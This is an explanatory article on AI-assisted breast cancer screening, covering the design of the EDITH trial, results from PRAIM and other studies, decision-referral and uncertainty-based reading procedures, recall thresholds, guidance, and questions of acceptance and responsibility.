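A large British trial, EDITH, will measure many of these effects in working services. The NHS has begun recruiting and will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the trial has a budget of £10 million and will last three years. Recruitment started in Cambridgeshire, according to Xinhua's *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (张, 2026).

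According to the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), about 30 centres will take part, with a target of 660,000 women. Each centre will run three procedures and randomly assign each clinic day to one of them, so all the women screened at a clinic on the same day have the same kind of reading.

| Group | Who reads | What goes to arbitration |
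|---|---|---|
| Ordinary double reading | Two people | Disagreements |
| AI as second reader | One person, then the AI | Disagreements |
| Triage to single reading | One person if the AI's score is low, two if it is high | Disagreements and all very high AI scores |

The readers in the triage group will know the AI's result, as in MASAI. MASAI recalled cases with very high scores by default, but EDITH will always send them to arbitration. This protects against careless dismissals and automatic recalls, but adds arbitration work for cases on which the readers may already agree.

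According to ISRCTN, a single third reader or a panel will arbitrate, and at least two people will make the final decisions about cancer detection. University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) repeated the two-person commitment in May, but by November the university's *Information for the public* said only that at least one human expert will look at all images. One person can return a woman to routine screening in both AI groups, so the commitment makes sense only for decisions to recall. If it still applies there, a second person must also look at every case that both the first reader and the AI flag, and the saving will be slightly smaller than expected from the number of avoided second reads.

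The researchers will randomly assign each centre one approved AI product. They have not publicly named the products. Towards the end of the trial, they will run all the participating suppliers' systems on its mammograms to find out which works best with each make of X-ray machine.

The two main outcomes are the cancer detection rate and the recall rate. The researchers will consider one more cancer detected per 1,000 women a worthwhile gain and will accept up to two more recalls per 1,000. In a national programme of 2 million examinations a year, two more recalls per 1,000 would mean 4,000 more diagnostic appointments. By Vejborg's estimate, these would take as much time as 120,000 to 200,000 reads, or 6% to 10% of the second reads that AI could replace.

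EDITH will count ordinary reads, arbitrations and appointments after recall, so it can compare added work with avoided reads in the same centres. It will also record how often the AI fails. Women whose mammograms the software cannot process will have two human readers but will still count in their clinic day's group. The measured saving will therefore include them, unlike the headline figures from GEMINI and from Warren and colleagues.

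The researchers also plan to examine how readers' performance varies with experience, reading volume, list length and time on task. With hundreds of thousands of women and about 30 centres, they may show whether less experienced readers respond differently to AI, which the small experiments in London and France could not show.

The comparison will not include the cost of each centre's introductory period. For a short time after a centre joins, two people will still read the mammograms while the AI also runs, so that staff can check the system and get used to its results. Any service that adopts AI would probably need a similar period, during which it would pay for the software without saving any reads.

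### Costs and the need for radiologists

Even an accurate count of hours does not show whether AI saves money. A service must pay for the software and the systems that connect it to the image archive, and an hour of a consultant's arbitration costs more than an hour of a radiographer's reading. EDITH includes a detailed study of the cost of reading mammograms with AI. The researchers will compare the cost to the NHS of all three procedures, estimate cost-effectiveness for each product and for different groups of women, and assess the effect on NHS capacity.

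The price of the software matters a great deal because a single read costs so little. As a hypothetical example, if a reader costs an employer £100 an hour and does 50 reads an hour, each read costs £2. A software charge of £2 per examination would then cancel the entire saving on second reads, and any added arbitration would be an extra cost. AI could still be worth buying at that price if it found more cancers early or if there were no reader to hire.

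In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the start of recruitment but warns that EDITH will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists to cut delays for patients. Even 56 freed posts would be a small fraction of the 2,313 that the college says are missing across all branches of radiology, and some of the 56 would be radiographers' posts.

According to its ISRCTN entry, EDITH was due to enrol women from May 2026 to November 2028, but recruitment began about six months late. The first analysis, of cancers found and women recalled, will come at the end of the four-year trial, probably in 2029 or 2030. The final analysis cannot happen until every woman has had another screening round or more than three years of follow-up. For women who join in late 2028, that means the end of 2031 at the earliest, so British services will have to plan their staffing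 for several years without EDITH's figures on interval cancers.

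## Which decisions are left to people and which pass to the AI

The two ways of using AI that EDITH will test give the software different decisions to make. Five decisions determine how a mammogram is handled: where to set the threshold for a flag, how many people look at the images, whether to call for a review, whether to close the case as normal and whether to order a recall. The table shows who makes each decision in five designs.

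| Design | Sets the threshold | Decides how many people look | Can call for a review | Closes a case as normal | Orders a recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as second reader (Stockholm, London) | Researchers or the supplier | Fixed procedure: one, and more after a flag | The reader or the AI | The reader and the AI together, or arbitrators | Arbitrators; in some services, the reader and the AI together |
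| Triage to single reading (MASAI) | Researchers, on the supplier's scale | The AI | A reader | One reader, two at the highest scores, or a consensus meeting | A reader or a consensus meeting |
| AI as an additional reader (GEMINI, Hungary) | Researchers or the service | Fixed procedure: two, and more after a flag | A reader or the AI | Two readers and the AI together, or senior reviewers | Readers, arbitrators or senior reviewers |
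| Safety net (Germany) | Researchers and the supplier | Fixed procedure: two, and more after a flag | A reader, sometimes after a warning from the AI | Two readers, or a consensus conference | A consensus conference |
| AI decides when it is confident (Dutch simulation) | Researchers | The AI: none or at least two | A reader, if the AI is unsure | The AI alone, or readers | The AI alone, or readers |

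People set the threshold in every design, but they are often not the ones who read the mammograms. In Hungary, the provider chose a threshold its staff could cope with. The AI's results can also change without any decision by the service. During the German study, the software was updated ten times, and the AI models behind it changed three times.

### When neither the reader nor the AI flags a case

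When AI is the second reader, people can overrule its flags, and usually do. But if the AI and the first reader both classify a mammogram as normal, nobody else looks at it.

In the ScreenTrustCAD calculation for one radiologist and the AI, 50,609 of the 55,581 women (91%) would not have had a consensus meeting.

The trial also suggests how much a second person would add, because another radiologist did read those 50,609 mammograms. That radiologist's flags led to the discovery of eight cancers, or one for about every 6,300 reads. In the meta-analysis of ordinary double reading, the second reader found one more cancer for about every 2,300 reads. The AI therefore seems to provide much, but not all, of the second reader's value. Because the trial's rate is based on only eight cancers, the true rate could easily be half or twice as high.

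When the AI triages exams to single reading, nobody checks a reader who dismisses the AI's mark. With AI as second reader, the same disagreement would go to arbitration, which gives more protection against one person's oversight. Neither design catches a cancer that both the reader and the AI miss.

### Warnings that a radiologist may refuse

In the German safety net, the AI can prompt a radiologist to look again but can't send the case further. Eisemann and colleagues studied this design in PRAIM, which followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists still read every mammogram. For each case, each radiologist could choose between the usual viewing software and a viewer from Vara, a company that employs some of the researchers.

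Vara's viewer tagged the least suspicious examinations, more than half of the total, as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed no tag or warning at first. If the radiologist then judged the mammogram to be normal, a warning appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist had to accept or reject it. A radiologist who accepted the warning changed the assessment, but a consensus conference could still decide against recall.

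For 260,739 women, at least one radiologist used the viewer. The AI rated 3,959 of their examinations as highly suspicious but showed a warning for 2,233, because the radiologists using the viewer had already flagged the rest. The radiologists accepted 1,077 warnings (48%) and rejected the other 1,156. They also sent 8,032 cases to a consensus conference although the AI had tagged them as normal.

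| | Warnings that radiologists accepted | Cases sent to consensus despite a "normal" tag |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,077 | 8,032 |
| Women recalled | 541 | 1,905 |
| Cancers found | 204 | 20 |
| Share of cases with cancer | 18.9% | 0.2% |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 38% | 1% |

About one in five accepted warnings led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with one in 400 of the cases that radiologists referred despite a "normal" tag. Those referrals accounted for 16% of all recalls in the AI group but only 1% of its cancers.

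The two columns don't fairly compare the AI with the radiologists, because they come from opposite ends of the AI's scale and every accepted warning also had a radiologist's support. But 9% of the warnings led to a cancer diagnosis, even if the 1,156 refused warnings are included and none of those women had cancer.

Eisemann and colleagues write that the service would have missed the 204 cancers without the warnings. That is probably too strong, because each woman had a second radiologist who may have flagged some of the same cancers independently. The published counts don't show how often this happened, so 204 is the most that the warnings can have added.

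It is also unclear how many cancers the radiologists dismissed when they refused a warning. Eisemann and colleagues planned to look for these cancers after two to three years of follow-up. They say that refusing a warning could have either prevented an unnecessary recall or missed a chance to find cancer early.

### Radiologists chose when to use the AI

Because radiologists could use either viewer, they could also choose to read a case without the AI, a decision the table above omits. Some read the examinations tagged "normal" in Vara's viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. As a result, 59.4% of examinations in the AI group had a "normal" tag, compared with 53.3% in the control group.

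Readers avoided Vara's viewer for difficult cases partly for practical reasons. Consensus conferences ran more smoothly when all the readers had marked the images in the same software, and for part of the study the viewer couldn't enlarge all four images at once. Their choice is therefore not clear evidence of distrust, but it meant that the AI could not warn them about those cases.

This behaviour put more of the suspicious examinations in the control group, which made a simple comparison between the groups misleading. Eisemann and colleagues had to replace their original analysis with one that gave the most weight to examinations about equally likely to be read with either viewer.

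| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers per 1,000 women, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers per 1,000 women, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Consensus conferences per 1,000 women, adjusted | 112.7 | 111.1 |

The adjusted detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). More than half of the difference comes from the adjustment, so the result depends heavily on whether the statistical model is right. The researchers found little sign of remaining bias in several tests, including one with a made-up intervention that should have had no effect, but a randomised trial would be more convincing.

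The "normal" tag may also have influenced how radiologists read. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor a warning. The AI also rated the control group's mammograms, but its ratings were hidden, which allows a rough check of what happened when radiologists couldn't see the tag.

| Examinations the AI rated as normal | AI group | Control group |
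|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers per 1,000 examinations | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Radiologists in the AI group referred these cases just as often but found about half as many cancers per examination. They may have overlooked some because the tag reassured them. But the numbers are small, and the examinations in the two groups may have differed because radiologists chose which ones to read with AI.

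### Letting the AI decide when it is confident

The German software grew out of decision referral, in which the AI decides the cases it is most certain about and a person decides the rest. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) tested this approach on old German mammograms. Vara paid for the study and employed several of the researchers.

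The method uses two thresholds. Below the lower one, the AI closes the examination as normal. Above the upper one, it marks the examination as suspicious. A radiologist reads everything in between without seeing the AI's result. The researchers set both thresholds on one collection of mammograms and tested them on 82,851 examinations from two other screening sites.

In the table, sensitivity is the share of screen-detected cancers that the method flagged before any consensus conference. Ordinary double reading would score 100% by definition.

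| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Examinations the AI closed as normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist without AI | 87.2% | 93.4% | None |
| AI deciding every case | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral, main version | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Decision referral, closing more cases and flagging fewer | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Decision referral, closing fewer cases and flagging more | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

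The AI was less accurate than a radiologist when it decided every case, but it did better than a radiologist on cases at the two ends of its scale, so the combination did better than either alone. The last two rows show how much depends on the thresholds. Where the AI can close cases itself, whoever sets the lower threshold decides how many women's mammograms only the AI will read.

Leibig and colleagues assumed that radiologists would accept every confident AI result, but radiologists in PRAIM later rejected more than half of the warnings they saw. The test data left out interval cancers, so the study could not measure how often the AI would have closed the case of a woman later diagnosed with one. It also did not credit the AI for finding cancers that both original readers had missed.

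Eisemann and colleagues made a similar calculation with the PRAIM data, assuming that nobody had read the examinations tagged "normal". Reading would have fallen by 56.7%, and recalls would have been 15% lower than in the control group. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher, almost the same as in the actual study.

In the simulation, the service would have avoided 1,905 recalls and missed 20 cancers, or one cancer for every 95 recalls avoided. However, radiologists found those 20 cancers while they could see the "normal" tag. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 in the same number of examinations. Letting the AI close these cases may therefore miss more cancers than the 20 in the simulation.

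If AI closes more and more examinations without a radiologist reading them, screening will eventually miss many more cancers. In the Norwegian simulations in *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, detection hardly changed when AI closed examinations with scores of 1 to 5. When it closed those with scores of 1 to 9, the share of examinations in which screening found cancer fell from 0.61% to 0.53%, a loss of about one cancer in eight. Human reading of these low-scoring examinations still mattered in the first MASAI report. Radiologists found 36 of 244 cancers (15%) in examinations with scores of 1 to 9, nearly all of which had only one reader.

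A newer Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations used tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays taken from several angles into a layered image of the breast. Under the study's proposal, reported by Yao and Chae (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, radiologists would read only the examinations with high AI scores. This could cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Any cut of more than half leaves some women's images with no human reader.

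### Measuring the AI's uncertainty in the Netherlands

A very high or very low score doesn't always mean that the AI is reliable. Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center and colleagues therefore tested a "hybrid" procedure in which the AI gives both the probability of cancer and a measure of how uncertain that probability is (Radiological Society of North America, *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation*, 2025).

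The researchers used 41,469 examinations from Utrecht. They chose the thresholds on half of the data and tested them on the other half. The AI closed the case or ordered a recall when its prediction was certain, and two radiologists read the mammogram as usual when it was not.

The best measure of uncertainty was entropy, which is highest when the AI gives cancer and no cancer equal probability and falls as either becomes more likely. One woman with cancer had a probability score of 44 and an uncertainty of 0.98, so her case would have gone to radiologists.

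The AI gave confident results for 38% of examinations, which no radiologist would have read. The recall rate would have fallen from 23.9 to 23.6 per 1,000 women, and the detection rate from 6.7 to 6.6. On the examinations with confident results, the AI's sensitivity was 85.4%, compared with 88.9% for two radiologists, a difference of only about three cancers in this test.

The procedure would have missed a cancer in a 52-year-old woman whose mammogram had an uncertainty of 0.57. One radiologist had cleared the mammogram and the other had flagged it, and arbitration led to her recall and diagnosis. Under the procedure, the AI would have closed the case before the radiologists could disagree.

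According to RSNA, Verboom noted that the AI would decide to recall "19% of women" without a radiologist. This must mean 19% of the women recalled, since the service would recall only 2.4% of all women. Verboom suggests that having radiologists review these cases too may be more acceptable.

Such a review would add only about nine reads per 1,000 women, because the AI would order about 4.5 recalls and two radiologists would check each one. The hybrid procedure saves about 760 reads per 1,000 women. Nearly all of that saving comes from letting the AI close cases, so a shortage of readers is a poor reason to let it order recalls.

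In *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, Allegretto quotes the radiologist Pascal Baltzer, who praises the AI for leaving cases to radiologists "when appropriate". But these cases are harder. Verboom told Allegretto that radiologists also made more mistakes on examinations where the AI was uncertain. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to be in that group, so radiologists would read fewer mammograms, but a larger share of them would be difficult.

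### The case for giving the AI's flags more weight

After their London study, Warren and colleagues suggested that a very high AI score should lead directly to recall. MASAI's radiologists had a similar but weaker instruction for the top 1% of scores.

The MASAI figures give some support for direct recall. At least 136 (28%) of the 490 women in that top group had cancer, so recalling all 490 would have given a slightly higher share with cancer than the 25.5% among women recalled after ordinary double reading. But the radiologists found those 136 cancers without direct recall, so it would help only if some of the women they dismissed also had cancer.

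How many healthy women direct recall affects depends on the threshold, as three simulations in the review by Sossavi and colleagues show:

| Simulation | Rule for recall | Recall rate with AI | Recall rate in the comparison | Cancers per 1,000, with AI and in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich, 17,884 examinations | Any flag from the AI or one radiologist | 25.5% | 13.4% | 6.4 and 6.4 |
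| Danish capital region, 114,421 examinations | AI closes low scores and recalls at extremely high ones; two radiologists read the rest | 2.1% | 2.5% | 6.8 and 6.9 |
| Turkey, 18,421 examinations | AI closes low scores and recalls at high ones; one radiologist reads the rest | 4.5% | 6.3% | 5.4 and 3.7 |

In Munich, treating every flag as a recall would have nearly doubled the number of recalls without finding more cancers. This increase is an upper limit, because the researchers did not simulate a consensus conference. In the Danish simulation, the AI recalled only women whose score was above 9.989 out of 10. The total number of recalls fell, probably because the AI also closed many cases in which radiologists would have raised false alarms. The Turkish result looks best, but it overstates how accurate the AI would be on new mammograms, because the researchers chose the threshold using the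 same data they tested it on.

A milder option is to let arbitrators overrule any flag but require them to record why. PRAIM's viewer came close to this by making the radiologist accept or reject each warning. A service could then check after three years whether a recorded reason, such as "unchanged since the last mammogram", had been a safe one for dismissing a flag. Leibig and colleagues similarly argue that suppliers should have to monitor both the AI's results and the radiologists' responses.

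Recording reasons takes time, and it may push tired arbitrators towards recall if dismissing a flag requires more paperwork. In Britain, the screening software already requires a reason for every recall, so asking for one when arbitrators overrule a flag might make the two decisions equally demanding to record.

### The case for leaving arbitrators free

False alarms are the main argument for letting people overrule the AI. In London, recalling every woman whose AI flag the pairs dismissed would have more than doubled the recall rate. Supporters of direct recall can reply that they would apply it only to the highest scores, but arbitrators are least likely to dismiss those cases anyway. As a compromise, EDITH sends every case with a very high score to arbitration.

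Overdiagnosis is harder to judge. In PRAIM, the adjusted rate of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women with AI, while the rate of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. Of the 204 cancers found after accepted warnings, 61 (30%) were DCIS, compared with 19% of all cancers in the study. Detection of low-grade invasive cancers also rose, while detection of high-grade ones fell from 0.8 to 0.6 per 1,000.

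Eisemann and colleagues point out that finding some of these early cancers sooner could prevent invasive cancers later. But an arbitrator can't reliably tell from a mammogram which ones are harmless, so letting arbitrators overrule the AI is a crude protection against overdiagnosis. It reduces the number of early cancers found without necessarily sparing the women whose cancers are harmless. Following up the dismissed warnings could help, because it would show how many of the marked areas developed into cancers.

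Accountability is another reason to let the arbitrator overrule a flag. An arbitrator who can do so can take responsibility for the decision and explain it to the woman. If the procedure forces a recall, the arbitrator has to defend a decision that the software made. This argument is weaker for recalls than for closing cases, because further tests soon reveal an unnecessary recall, while a wrongly closed case may go unnoticed until the next screening.

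### Official guidance in Europe

The European Commission's breast cancer guideline advises against single reading supported by AI. It favours double reading with AI support over double reading without it. Both recommendations are conditional, and the expert panel rated the certainty of the evidence for each as very low.

The guideline's preferred option keeps both human readers, so it doesn't relieve a shortage of staff. The Capital Region of Denmark and Capio S:t Göran in Stockholm have gone further than the guideline suggests, since only one person reads many of their mammograms. The guideline has no separate recommendation for triage, in which some women have one reader and others have two.

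The recommendations were still in force in July 2026, but the panel decided on them in July 2023, according to the European Commission's *Working groups*. That was before PRAIM or the full results of MASAI were available.

Il Sole 24 Ore's *Oncological prevention* reports on new Italian guidance suggesting that not every screening mammogram needs two radiologists to read it. Silvia Deandrea, president of the Italian screening group Gisma, says the guidance goes further than the European recommendations. The European Commission's *European breast cancer guidelines* lists an Italian adaptation of the AI guideline, probably the same document, and says that Sweden is also adapting the guidelines.

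*Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2021) explains that the UK National Screening Committee advises on major changes to screening. A review for the committee, *Use of AI in breast cancer screening* (2021), found the evidence insufficient "in quality and quantity" to recommend AI for classifying mammograms.

The committee is concerned about more than accuracy. UK NSC's *Guidance on evaluating AI for use in breast screening* (2022) warns that any significant change could alter the balance between the benefits and harms of screening. UK NSC (2023) said that ongoing research was likely to change its position, and it sponsored a call for a study of how staff work with AI and how its use affects women's health. EDITH, which has the same public funder, appears to be the resulting study.

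The committee does not seem to have changed its formal position since. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI still not ready for routine use in mammography* restated it when reporting an evaluation at Derby's breast screening unit, where an AI had a higher recall rate than human readers and missed significantly more cancers. The hospital trust that runs the unit is now one of EDITH's centres.

Alexander Katalinic, who worked on PRAIM, says in AuntMinnieEurope's *How's AI working in breast cancer screening in Europe* that services using AI can justifiably give up double reading by people, citing PRAIM and MASAI. MASAI supports this view much better than PRAIM does. Two radiologists read every mammogram in PRAIM, so the study can't show what happens when one of them is removed. In their article, Eisemann and colleagues are more cautious and call for guidelines to define when AI could replace human double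 reading, after an assessment of the risks, benefits and legal implications.

### What women and radiologists accept

Verboom says several studies have found positive attitudes to AI among women who attend screening, but that most want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. AI as second reader, triage to single reading and the German safety net all meet that condition. Under the Dutch hybrid procedure, no radiologist would read 38% of examinations.

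Very few women declined to take part in MASAI, where a radiologist read every mammogram. Their participation does not show that they approved of the procedure, and some may not have given the AI much thought.

According to the University of Warwick's information sheet for EDITH, a woman who objects to AI before or during her appointment will have two human readers and no AI. If she objects afterwards, AI may already have been used in the reading, and the centre can't undo that. The researchers will record how many women opt out and ask them why. If many do, a service that adopts AI will need to keep more second readers than it would estimate from its reading figures.

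Evidence on radiologists is more scattered. Most of the London arbitrators trusted the AI only "somewhat", and the German radiologists often used it for examinations tagged "normal" but not for suspicious ones. People made the final decisions in both groups, so neither finding shows whether radiologists would accept an AI that closes cases alone.

### Who is responsible for a missed cancer

Leibig and colleagues point out that when a radiologist rejects a correct AI result, nobody can hold the algorithm directly accountable, so responsibility falls on the radiologist or the service. If the AI closes a case alone, no reader has made a mistake, and the woman would presumably have to turn to the service, the supplier or whoever set the threshold.

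Using AI as the second reader also leaves more records of women with cancer who were flagged but not recalled. In the London study, arbitration pairs did not recall 117 women with cancer whom the first reader or the AI had flagged, compared with 56 when both readers were human. The AI arm found slightly more cancers overall, but about twice as many women could later learn that a reader or the AI had flagged their mammogram. In hindsight, a box around the cancer can seem far more convincing than it did among dozens of false alarms.

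Arbitrators who expect blame for overruling an AI flag that turns out to be cancer may start to recall women they consider healthy. A service could reduce that pressure by deciding in advance how to review overruled flags, and by comparing each missed cancer with similar flags that proved harmless.

Women and radiologists were not asked in any of the trials described here whom they would hold responsible for an error. EDITH's sponsors have insurance, and women can take complaints about possible harm to an independent official at the university or hospital. The information sheet does not explain how responsibility would be divided between the reader, the screening centre and the AI's supplier.
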